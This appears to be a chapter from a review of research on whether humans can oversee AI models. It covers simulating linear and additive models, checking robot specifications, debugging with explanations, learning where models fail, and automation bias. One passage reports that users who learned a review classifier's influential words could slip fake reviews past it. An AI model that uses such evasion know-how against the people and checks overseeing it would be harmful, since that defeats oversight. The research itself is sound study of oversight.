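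People who had seen the coefficients correctly guessed the model's label 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. Both scores are barely above chance, and the difference was not significant, with only about 25 people in each group. The task was harder than the apartment one because nobody could see the coefficients while guessing. People did not learn to predict the model from 20 training reviews, even though they could try out their own edits, but the study did not test how well they could do with a full list of coefficients in front of them.

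The coefficients were more useful for editing. While the highlights were on the screen, people cut the model's confidence by an average of 21 percentage points and changed its label for 37% of reviews, compared with 8 points and 8% for people without them. Most of the advantage disappeared in the test, where people who had seen the highlights cut confidence by 9 points and the others by 6. That difference was borderline, and the paper's text and table report it at different levels of significance. The two groups changed about the same share of labels in the test.

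Arora and colleagues think editing is easier because it requires only a few facts about the model. Someone who has learned that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" can remove those words without knowing how the other words affect the result. To predict the label, they have to weigh those words against all the others. The easy questions about loan scorecards in the section on rule sets also required knowing only the direction of one effect.

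The researchers also trained a linear surrogate model to imitate BERT, a neural network that labels the same reviews, with 88% fidelity on new reviews. Participants who saw the surrogate's coefficients, along with the 20 strongest words for each label, later changed BERT's label for 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanation. They were no better at guessing BERT's label. People seem able to remember and use a short list of influential words, including people who want to get a fake review past the model.

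### Curves instead of coefficients

Counting features assumes that every feature is equally hard to read. That is untrue of generalised additive models, which replace each coefficient with a curve. The output is still a sum,

output = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

but each *f* can bend. In a lender's model of this type, a debt share of up to 30% might make no difference, with the score falling steeply after that. Users see one line graph per feature and add up the heights.

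Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, measured the difficulty of these graphs in visual chunks. A curve counts as one chunk, plus one for each change of direction, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three. They timed 305 people studying explanations of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 features, some shown as curves and some as straight lines or single bars. A straight-line graph added about one and a half times as much to the logarithm of reading time as a bar did, and a typical curved graph added nearly three times as much. These differences, along with people's age and memory of the graphs, explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

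The COGAM method uses these measures of cognitive load to simplify an additive model. It smooths some curves, turns others into bars and drops the least useful features. In the main study, 398 people saw a model of house prices as bars only, as the full set of curves or as a COGAM mixture. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the full set of curves, and redrew them more accurately from memory.

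When the explanation was back on the screen, people had to say how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another. This time they were most accurate with the full curves, less accurate with the mixture and least accurate with the bars. With a curve, a reader can compare its height at two points, but with a bar they have to multiply the change by a weight. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". The bars, the simplest explanation, were therefore the easiest to remember but the hardest to use for a counterfactual question, so an overseer who has the model at hand may need a different display from one working from memory.

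All of these readers had scored at least 80% on a screening test with graphs like the ones in the study. Of the 3,176 people who started one of the two surveys, 703 (22%) passed. Abdul and colleagues concluded that most lay users could not interpret such explanations effectively, though some of those who didn't pass may have been careless or in a hurry.

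## Finding faults in a whole model or policy

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a case and asked them about it. Someone who has to approve a model before anyone uses it starts without a case and has to search for an input that makes the model do something unacceptable. One such input proves that the model is faulty. If they find none, they have to decide whether the model is sound or they looked in the wrong places, because good cases prove that a model is sound only if they cover every possibility.

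### Three sensible rules for a robot

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that follows three rules:

1. If anyone is within two metres, stop until they have moved away.
2. While stopped, lock the wheels.
3. If the fire alarm sounds, leave by the nearest exit.

The first rule prevents collisions, the second keeps the robot from rolling into somebody on a slope, and the third clears it out of the corridors in an emergency. When the alarm sounds, the robot heads for the nearest exit, and so do the patients and staff. As soon as one of them comes within two metres, the robot stops in the doorway and locks its wheels. Nobody can push it aside, and it will not move while people are crowding behind it.

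Anyone asked what the robot will do in a doorway with people right behind it can work out the answer in seconds, but it is hard to think of the question. The fault appears only when an alarm, a narrow exit and a crowd coincide, and none of the rules mentions doorways. A rule set is easy to simulate when people can read each rule on its own, but that doesn't help them much to find a fault that comes from all three rules together.

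People can rarely check every possibility by hand. A robot that can move in four directions or stay put has five choices at each step, which gives 5³⁰, or nearly 10²¹, possible sequences of 30 steps. People instead have to reason about groups of routes at once or guess where faults are likely to be.

### Does the robot always win?

A policy is a set of rules for choosing actions. Some researchers write the limits on a robot's policy in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, and claim that this makes the robot's behaviour understandable to people. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None of the papers had tested the claims on anyone apart from the authors.

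The title stands for signal temporal logic, which uses symbols such as these:

- G[0,30] means that a condition holds at every moment from step 0 to step 30.
- F[0,30] means that it holds at one or more moments in that period.

Take a simple game in which a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one space of an opponent. A suitable specification is

G[0,30](distance to opponents > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at the goal),

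where ∧ means "and". Every route that obeys it wins. If somebody changes the first 30 to 20, the robot can still take a winning route, but it can also walk right up to an opponent at step 25. A person who checks the new version by looking for a winning route will find one and approve a faulty specification.

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults on a version of capture the flag. The blue team had to get a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers: the specification guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy it, or it allows plans that lose. Participants had practised with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer.

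On average, participants got 45% right. The specifications were presented as raw formulas, indented English translations, or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of a specification and how deeply its conditions were nested made no significant difference either, although people made slightly more mistakes on the more complex ones. Siu told MIT News (2023) that no specification was longer than the equivalent of a paragraph, far less than a real system would need.

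Participants also tended to approve specifications. Half of the specifications were valid, and participants judged these correctly more often than not, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped searching once they found a winning plan. The average score understates the problem for oversight, because people did worst on the specifications that an overseer most needs to reject.

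Expertise helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity with formal logic and accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal logic well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The others were more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Thirteen experts is a small group, and Siu and colleagues point out that people who work with formal logic don't necessarily practise checking specifications by hand.

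### Making people show a losing route

People might do better if they had to produce evidence for their answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up, also called *STL*, with 55 people and a simpler game. In the game, one robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a stationary opponent. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

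One group only read and answered. The other two groups had to draw routes on the grid first, which the researchers call active learning. They had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the specification.

The readers scored 62%, the people who drew routes without feedback scored 66%, and those who drew them with feedback scored 67%. These differences were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to 36–40 minutes.

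The overall score of 65% looks much better than the 45% in the earlier study, but the two scores have different baselines. Random guessing gets a third of the answers right with three options and half with two. Siu's participants could also recognise that a specification was faulty and still lose the point by choosing the wrong kind of fault. The last row of the table corrects for guessing in the same rough way as for Slack's experiment:

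| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Estimated share of answers people knew | 18% | 30% |

The correction shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 12, and other differences could explain the rest. Hurley and colleagues used a different game and left out eight people who had given up. The correction is also crude, since Siu's participants did not guess evenly. Calling every specification in Siu's experiment valid would have scored 50% on average, which is more than the participants scored. Neither study's score would be acceptable for approving a real robot.

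The routes people drew help explain why the exercise failed. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When a specification was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. Some people therefore rejected a faulty specification for a bad reason, because they had drawn a losing route that it already ruled out. Three winning routes are also weak evidence for approving a specification, since it is faulty if it allows even one losing route.

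One participant described a better strategy. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and checked whether it could. If it couldn't, they checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This turns a vague search into two specific ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, do better than logicians.

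### Misreading the logic itself

A search for faults can also fail because the person checking misunderstands a rule. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, a related language that describes the order of events. Over two years they ran three written surveys and a round in which people thought aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula.

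Researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those students made. Some errors involved "finally" and "until". The logic's "until" is easy to misread because it differs from the everyday word. In English, "the gate stays shut until the train has passed" suggests that the gate then opens, but the corresponding formula also allows the gate to stay shut for good. People also left out "always" and "eventually" where the meaning required them, or added them where it didn't.

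Translating English into logic produced the most errors. Greenman and colleagues consider this the critical direction, because a subtle mistake in a specification can lead to a faulty system. The mistake would also be hard for a reviewer to find, since the formula may look like a reasonable version of what its author meant.

People judging a single sequence of events did better than Siu's participants, who judged all possible plans. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the single-sequence answers and found traces of the same lean towards approval, as participants had more difficulty with sequences that did not satisfy the formula. The participants judging single sequences were trained in the logic and had only two options, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having to search. The reanalysis does suggest that the lean towards approval is not limited to beginners.

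### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Professionals who build models can use charts and run their own tests, which should help them find faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each had one model, the data behind it and a tool for inspecting it. Six people had an additive model, with a curve for each feature. The other five had an ensemble of trees and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

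The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Real datasets contain such errors when somebody fills in missing values with an average. The model's predicted incomes then had a spike at age 38. For each problem, the researchers asked a question that directed people to the relevant part of the model, and they counted any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer as finding the problem.

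| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages appeared as 38 | 4 |
| Two features contained the same information | 3 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer had three different names | 1 |

People found an average of 2.5 problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain the oddities away. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. This participant saw the spike but took it as a discovery about incomes rather than a symptom of bad data.

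Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw normal charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but these people rated it about as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to mention suspicions. About two thirds of all participants rated the model above the midpoint for readiness.

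Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score on the charts for single predictions meant, and about 2% could do so for the other charts. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. People with more experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Skill may therefore offer some protection, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

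Better teaching might also help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) stresses the need for well-designed tutorials. Most of the ten practitioners in that study successfully used a different explanation tool to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. Kaur's participants had a tutorial too, but the two results are compatible because answering questions with a tool is easier than finding a fault.

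### Faults that nobody has warned about

A model can also learn a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but is irrelevant to the task. If most X-rays of young children come from one hospital, a model that estimates bone age may learn to associate that hospital's tag with young bones. It will then make mistakes on X-rays from elsewhere.

Researchers often recommend using explanations to find such cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that participants could not identify defective models from attributions, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Participants relied mainly on the model's predictions instead.

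A later experiment tested whether it helps to know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some heard in advance that the model might rely on irrelevant cues, and others did not. The table gives the median recommendation for a faulty model, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely":

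| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. Part of the drop may have been general caution, since people who saw training images also gave a sound model a median rating of 3. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

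This method is useful once somebody suspects a cue, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images that contain the tag, and the method measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. If nobody thinks to test for the tag, the scores for other concepts don't reveal the problem. Heat maps don't require a list of concepts, but in Adebayo's tests on X-rays, they often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, so an overseer relying on them could reject a sound model.

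*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some methods may be effective after all. But people can miss the necessary information even when an explanation contains it, as happened with the spike at age 38.

### Novices who repaired an email sorter

People can find and fix faults under more favourable conditions. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. The program had learned from only ten messages, so it made many mistakes.

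The program used a method called naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × r₁ × r₂ × …

The first term uses the number of messages already in each folder. Each *r* is how many times more likely a word is to appear in a hockey message than in a baseball one. "Canadian" was about twice as likely, so each appearance roughly doubled the odds of hockey.

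Forty participants could see the words and their weights. They could add or remove words, drag a bar to change a weight, and undo any change that made things worse. After every change, the program marked the predictions that had changed. The other 37 could correct the program only by moving messages to the right folder.

Participants who could edit the words removed most of the program's original ten and added about 35 of their own. They labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the other group, yet their sorters scored higher, with an average F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.77. F1 combines the share of a folder's messages that belong there with the share of the relevant messages that reached the folder, and a perfect sorter scores 1.

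They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program works. This overstates their advantage, because they could see a list of important words during the test and the other group could not. Even with this help, they averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size. They had learned little about the model beyond the part they could edit.

After the experiment, the researchers retrained the sorters to use every word instead of a short list. The sorters of people who had only labelled messages then scored 0.94, against 0.87 for those of people who had edited words. Seeing and editing a small model helped most when there were few labelled messages, but with plenty of them, a larger model that nobody had edited by hand did better.

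### What made the email sorter easier to fix

Kulesza's participants could easily recognise a mistake, because most people can tell a message about hockey from one about baseball. They were also shown the program's mistakes, so they didn't have to invent a message that would confuse it. Siu's participants had to construct the failure themselves, and Kaur's had to realise that a pattern in a chart was an error. In Adebayo's experiment, a hint about what to look for helped with at least one method, much as a warning about odd apartments helped people correct a model's price estimates.

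Faults in the email sorter were also mostly independent of one another. Removing a misleading word usually helps regardless of the other words, but nobody can judge whether the hospital robot's wheel lock is safe without considering the rules about people and fire alarms.

The two programs also gave different feedback. Kulesza's showed people whether an edit had moved messages to the right folder, which was their goal. Hurley's showed people whether a route obeyed the specification, but not whether they had missed a losing route. This may be why feedback in Hurley's experiment reduced complaints of confusion without significantly improving accuracy.

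The standard of success was also lower for the sorter. An F1 score of 0.85 counted as a good result even though many messages were still in the wrong folder, while a specification fails if it permits even one disastrous route. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

Having a computer do the searching could make checking a robot more like fixing the sorter. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people routes that only just satisfy a specification, since these are likely to include the awkward cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples of what a formula permits. The research team, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful for correcting their own definitions of dangerous traffic situations. They did not run a controlled test, but the approach suits people because they seem to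 be good at recognising a problem when they see it. For example, a hospital manager who would never think to ask about doorways would object immediately to a simulated fire drill in which the robot blocks the exit.

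## Learning when to override: how complicated the pattern of errors is

Once somebody has found a model's fault, the people who use it may not need to simulate the model. The lender's forest of 100 trees makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 applications, and 280 of them involve the 300 applicants with no debts. A clerk who knows this can send those 300 applications to an experienced colleague and accept the forest's output for everyone else, without reading any of the trees. If the colleague always decides correctly, only 120 mistakes remain.

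A model's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposed two properties that should make this boundary easier to learn. The first is parsimony, or how short a description of the errors can be. For example, "no debts" is a single condition. The second is how reliably the description separates errors from successes. The forest is wrong for 93% of applicants with no debts and about 1% of the others, so "no debts" is fairly reliable.

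Real boundaries can be noisier for several reasons. A model may get some borderline cases wrong because its developers kept it simple. It may use facts the clerk can't see, so two applicants who look identical to the clerk get different outputs. The outcome may also depend partly on chance, as when a borrower unexpectedly loses a job.

### An assembly line and a machine called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game on Mechanical Turk. Workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin gave an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

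The game assigned defects at random, so nobody could learn to recognise them. Workers could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, using the feedback after each choice. If Marvin is right about a certain kind of object with probability *p*, accepting its answer earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A worker should therefore override Marvin on any kind of object it gets right less than 80% of the time, even if it is right more often than not. In general, accepting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than loss ÷ (loss + gain). If a wrong acceptance costs 99 times what a right one earns, the model has to be right more than 99% of the time for accepting to be worthwhile.

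One worker's record shows how people learned. Marvin was wrong only about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. After further losses, the worker began to override those too. The worker then made another mistake on a small red circle before apparently realising that colour didn't matter. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

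The worker's first idea of the pattern was too narrow, but an idea can also be too broad, as when somebody overrides Marvin on all small objects. Under these payoffs, an unnecessary override gives up 4 cents and accepting a wrong answer loses 16, so it is safer to start with a broad idea and narrow it down. But the worker has to accept some of Marvin's answers to earn anything.

### More features and more patterns

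Workers scored higher when one pair of conditions, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when there were two pairs, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, even though the extra features were unrelated to the errors.

Counting the possible patterns helps to explain both results. With *n* yes-or-no features, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to choose two of them and four ways to set their values, which gives

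2*n*(*n* − 1) possible patterns with two conditions.

There are 12 possible two-feature patterns when objects have three features and 112 when they have eight. If Marvin gets a small red circle wrong and the only features are size, colour and shape, three patterns could explain the mistake: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. With eight features, 28 patterns could explain a single mistake. If two patterns are at work, there are 66 possible pairs with three features and 6,216 with eight, although some pairs reduce to a simpler pattern. Each mistake may also be evidence about only one of the two patterns.

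For a given number of features, scores rose when the researchers added conditions to a single pattern, for example by changing "red" to "red and square", so a longer description was not always harder to learn. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of object. A pattern with one condition covers four of them, a pattern with two covers two, and a pattern with three covers one. A worker who simply remembers what went wrong has less to remember when the pattern is narrow. Adding an "or" also makes the description longer, but it gives people a second group of errors to discover.

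The experiment had 25 workers in each condition. To exclude people who weren't trying, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter, leaving about 19 per condition. Some of those removed may have tried hard and failed to find the pattern, so ordinary users would probably do worse than these scores suggest.

### When errors can happen anywhere

In the games described so far, Marvin was always wrong when an object fitted the pattern and always right otherwise. The researchers also tried three noisier versions. The last two columns of this table apply the formula above to each version:

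| Wrong when the object fits | Wrong when it does not fit | Accepting when it fits | Accepting when it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best strategy is to override Marvin when the object fits the pattern and accept its answer otherwise. In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% during the game, although noise made the pattern harder to learn. In the last version, it stayed near 50%.

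The last version is harder because a mistake no longer proves that the object fits the pattern. A worker who loses 16 cents on a large blue square may start to suspect large objects, blue objects or squares, when the mistake was one of the 15% that follow no pattern. The payoffs may also have contributed, because accepting Marvin's answer on a safe object earned only 1 cent on average, so a worker who gave up and pressed "compute" every time lost very little.

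This matters when an organisation has to choose between models. Suppose one loan model is right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random. Another is right 92% of the time, but all its errors are on self-employed applicants. They make up 10% of applicants, and the model gets 80% of them wrong. Under Marvin's payoffs, a clerk who accepts every recommendation earns an average of 3.0 cents per application with the first model and 2.4 with the second. A clerk who knows where the second model fails can override it for every self-employed applicant and earn 3.6 cents. The less accurate model is then the better choice, but only if someone has found the pattern and told the clerk.

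### Updates that move the errors

What people learn about a model's errors can become outdated when the model is updated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its predictions for them.

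The researchers tested this with a 150-round version of the Marvin game. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, and an update halfway through raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for instance, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. The first group's scores improved, but the second group's ended up lower than those of workers who had no update.

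Someone who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per round when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. The update is therefore worth 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, which is less than the person loses by accepting one unexpected mistake.

Ordinary retraining often moves errors in this way. The researchers trained two types of model to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The larger dataset improved performance every time, but the new models were right about only 40% to 76% of the cases the old ones had got right (66% for the logistic regression that predicted unpaid loans).

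Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the score that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old model got right.

A larger *λ* penalizes new errors more heavily. In the researchers' tests, this avoided some new errors with little loss of performance, but avoiding nearly all of them reduced performance more. The penalty covers every case the old model got right, whether or not its users had learned to rely on the model there.

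### Telling people where a model fails

Marvin's players had to lose money to find its weak spots. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether it helps to tell people about an AI's weak spots in advance. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers plus a note whenever a case belonged to a group that the AI handled badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

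Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 in one group where it was weak, and 1 of the 5 in another. The researchers set these answers in advance, so everyone saw the same number of mistakes.

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people working alone. They did not on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. On birds, they also scored higher than the AI. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any task than that of people who had the AI without the notes, so the evidence that the notes themselves raised overall accuracy is weak.

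The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People could tell them apart when working alone, did worse when they saw only the AI's answer, and recovered when a note warned them about the confusion. With reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the groups where the AI was weak, which were very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. This is surprising, because a review has only two possible labels, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the note read "20% accurate" would have been right four times out of five. People working alone were right on about 56% of all reviews, so many participants may have had no better answer of their own and not thought to reverse the AI's.

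A person who recognises a likely error may therefore still be unable to correct it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) think this explains a result from 2023. Mozannar and colleagues had taught people where the language model GPT-3.5-turbo tended to fail on a multiple-choice test of many subjects, but the teaching did not improve people's accuracy when they answered with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues reused the questions and the descriptions of the model's weaknesses, but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question.

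Of 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, 18 got better at anticipating failures after the teaching. They saw the same questions before and after, and no comparison group repeated them without being taught, so practice may account for some of the gain. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. A short description is not much use if people can't tell which cases it covers, and participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that they didn't fit.

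Researchers disagree about whether language models have weak spots that people can learn. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that their errors come "without any clustering around particular topics". Stringham and colleagues found some clustering. They looked for school mathematics skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Users of GPT-4o would have less to learn, but if they avoided using it for that skill, they would still face almost nine tenths of its mistakes. Both models are now old, and grouping the problems by something other than school curriculum skills might reveal more clustering.

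### Errors that make no sense to people

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people rejected correct descriptions of an AI's errors. The study was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Participants played a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had planted rules that made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. When a rule applied, the helper stopped attacking and just moved towards the enemy. One rule applied whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

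That pattern has only two conditions and is completely reliable, so by Bansal's measures it should be easy to learn. But few players would think to check whether they had an odd number of marines. Participants had spent 50 to 100 hours playing StarCraft II, and many explained the helper's behaviour in human terms, such as "It is scared of the big enemies." Some decided after a few failures that the helper was terrible. Others understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

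The researchers then took participants through recorded battles, with explanations of what had influenced each of the helper's actions and clear examples of good and bad play. Afterwards, people predicted the helper's failures better, chose better moments to use it and scored higher. Many also prevented failures by moving their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

This account of the study doesn't give the number of participants or the effect sizes. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL* also reports that the evaluation supported all the main hypotheses, but the company led the project, under a contract worth nearly $8 million. The explanations also required a lot of guidance, including a tutorial and reading them aloud, which few workplaces would provide for every tool.

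Understanding a system does not always make people more careful with it. In *From Use to Oversight*, a 2026 experiment, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who read about how the assistant worked understood it better than those who read about what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did so in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They expected an AI that fails on easy tasks to put people off more than one that fails on hard tasks. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Some people saw errors on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid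 for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration should have been willing to pay up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, so bids fell much less than these maximums did. However, people had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. Bids averaged 23 cents among people who had seen errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant.

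These averages show how willing people were to use the tool overall. They do not show whether people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid less for simple diagrams specifically, as they would if they had learned the error boundary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a pattern unlike human errors can still be easy to learn if people can see it clearly. They propose testing this with errors that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

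## Automation bias when the aid shows its workings

People who know that a model makes mistakes can still accept its errors because they stop checking. *Automation* describes experiments from the 1990s in which Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and other colleagues studied this tendency and called it automation bias. Airlines were adding computers to cockpits to reduce human error, and the researchers suspected that the computers also led to a new kind of error. The European Union's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name.

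### Two kinds of error in a simulated cockpit

In one experiment, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. The instructions said that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

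The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Missing a problem because an aid did not flag it is an omission error. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Students made an average of 3.92 of the six possible commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

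The information they needed was on the screen each time. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events compared with 83.7 without it, because the aid was right about most events. An airline that looked only at total scores would have seen the improvement and missed the new errors.

Omission errors also occur with current medical tools. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly suggested nothing was there. Eye tracking showed they looked at those images less closely.

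Skitka's aid gave instructions without reasons. People might follow a wrong instruction less often if they could see what it was based on, and many experiments have since tested this.

### More agreement or better judgment

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Measuring it requires separate figures for right and wrong advice. Suppose a clerk receives 100 loan recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table shows what the clerk might do with the recommendations alone, and two ways in which an explanation could change that:

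| What the clerk sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Explanation that improves judgment | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 87 |
| Explanation that increases agreement | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

Both explanations lead to more right decisions. But in the last row the clerk has only become more agreeable, and catches 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. Total accuracy still rises, because most of the advice is right. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the change in accuracy is

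*p* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice).

The agreeable clerk's accuracy rises by 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. If the model were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by 7.5 points.

Showing people more of an aid's reasoning has had different effects in different studies. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people who saw more of the reasoning accepted 94% of the aid's right advice, compared with 88% for people who saw less. Both groups rejected wrong advice about equally often, so judgment improved modestly overall. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), an explanation raised people's trust in an aid from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they followed wrong advice, which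 averaged 71%.

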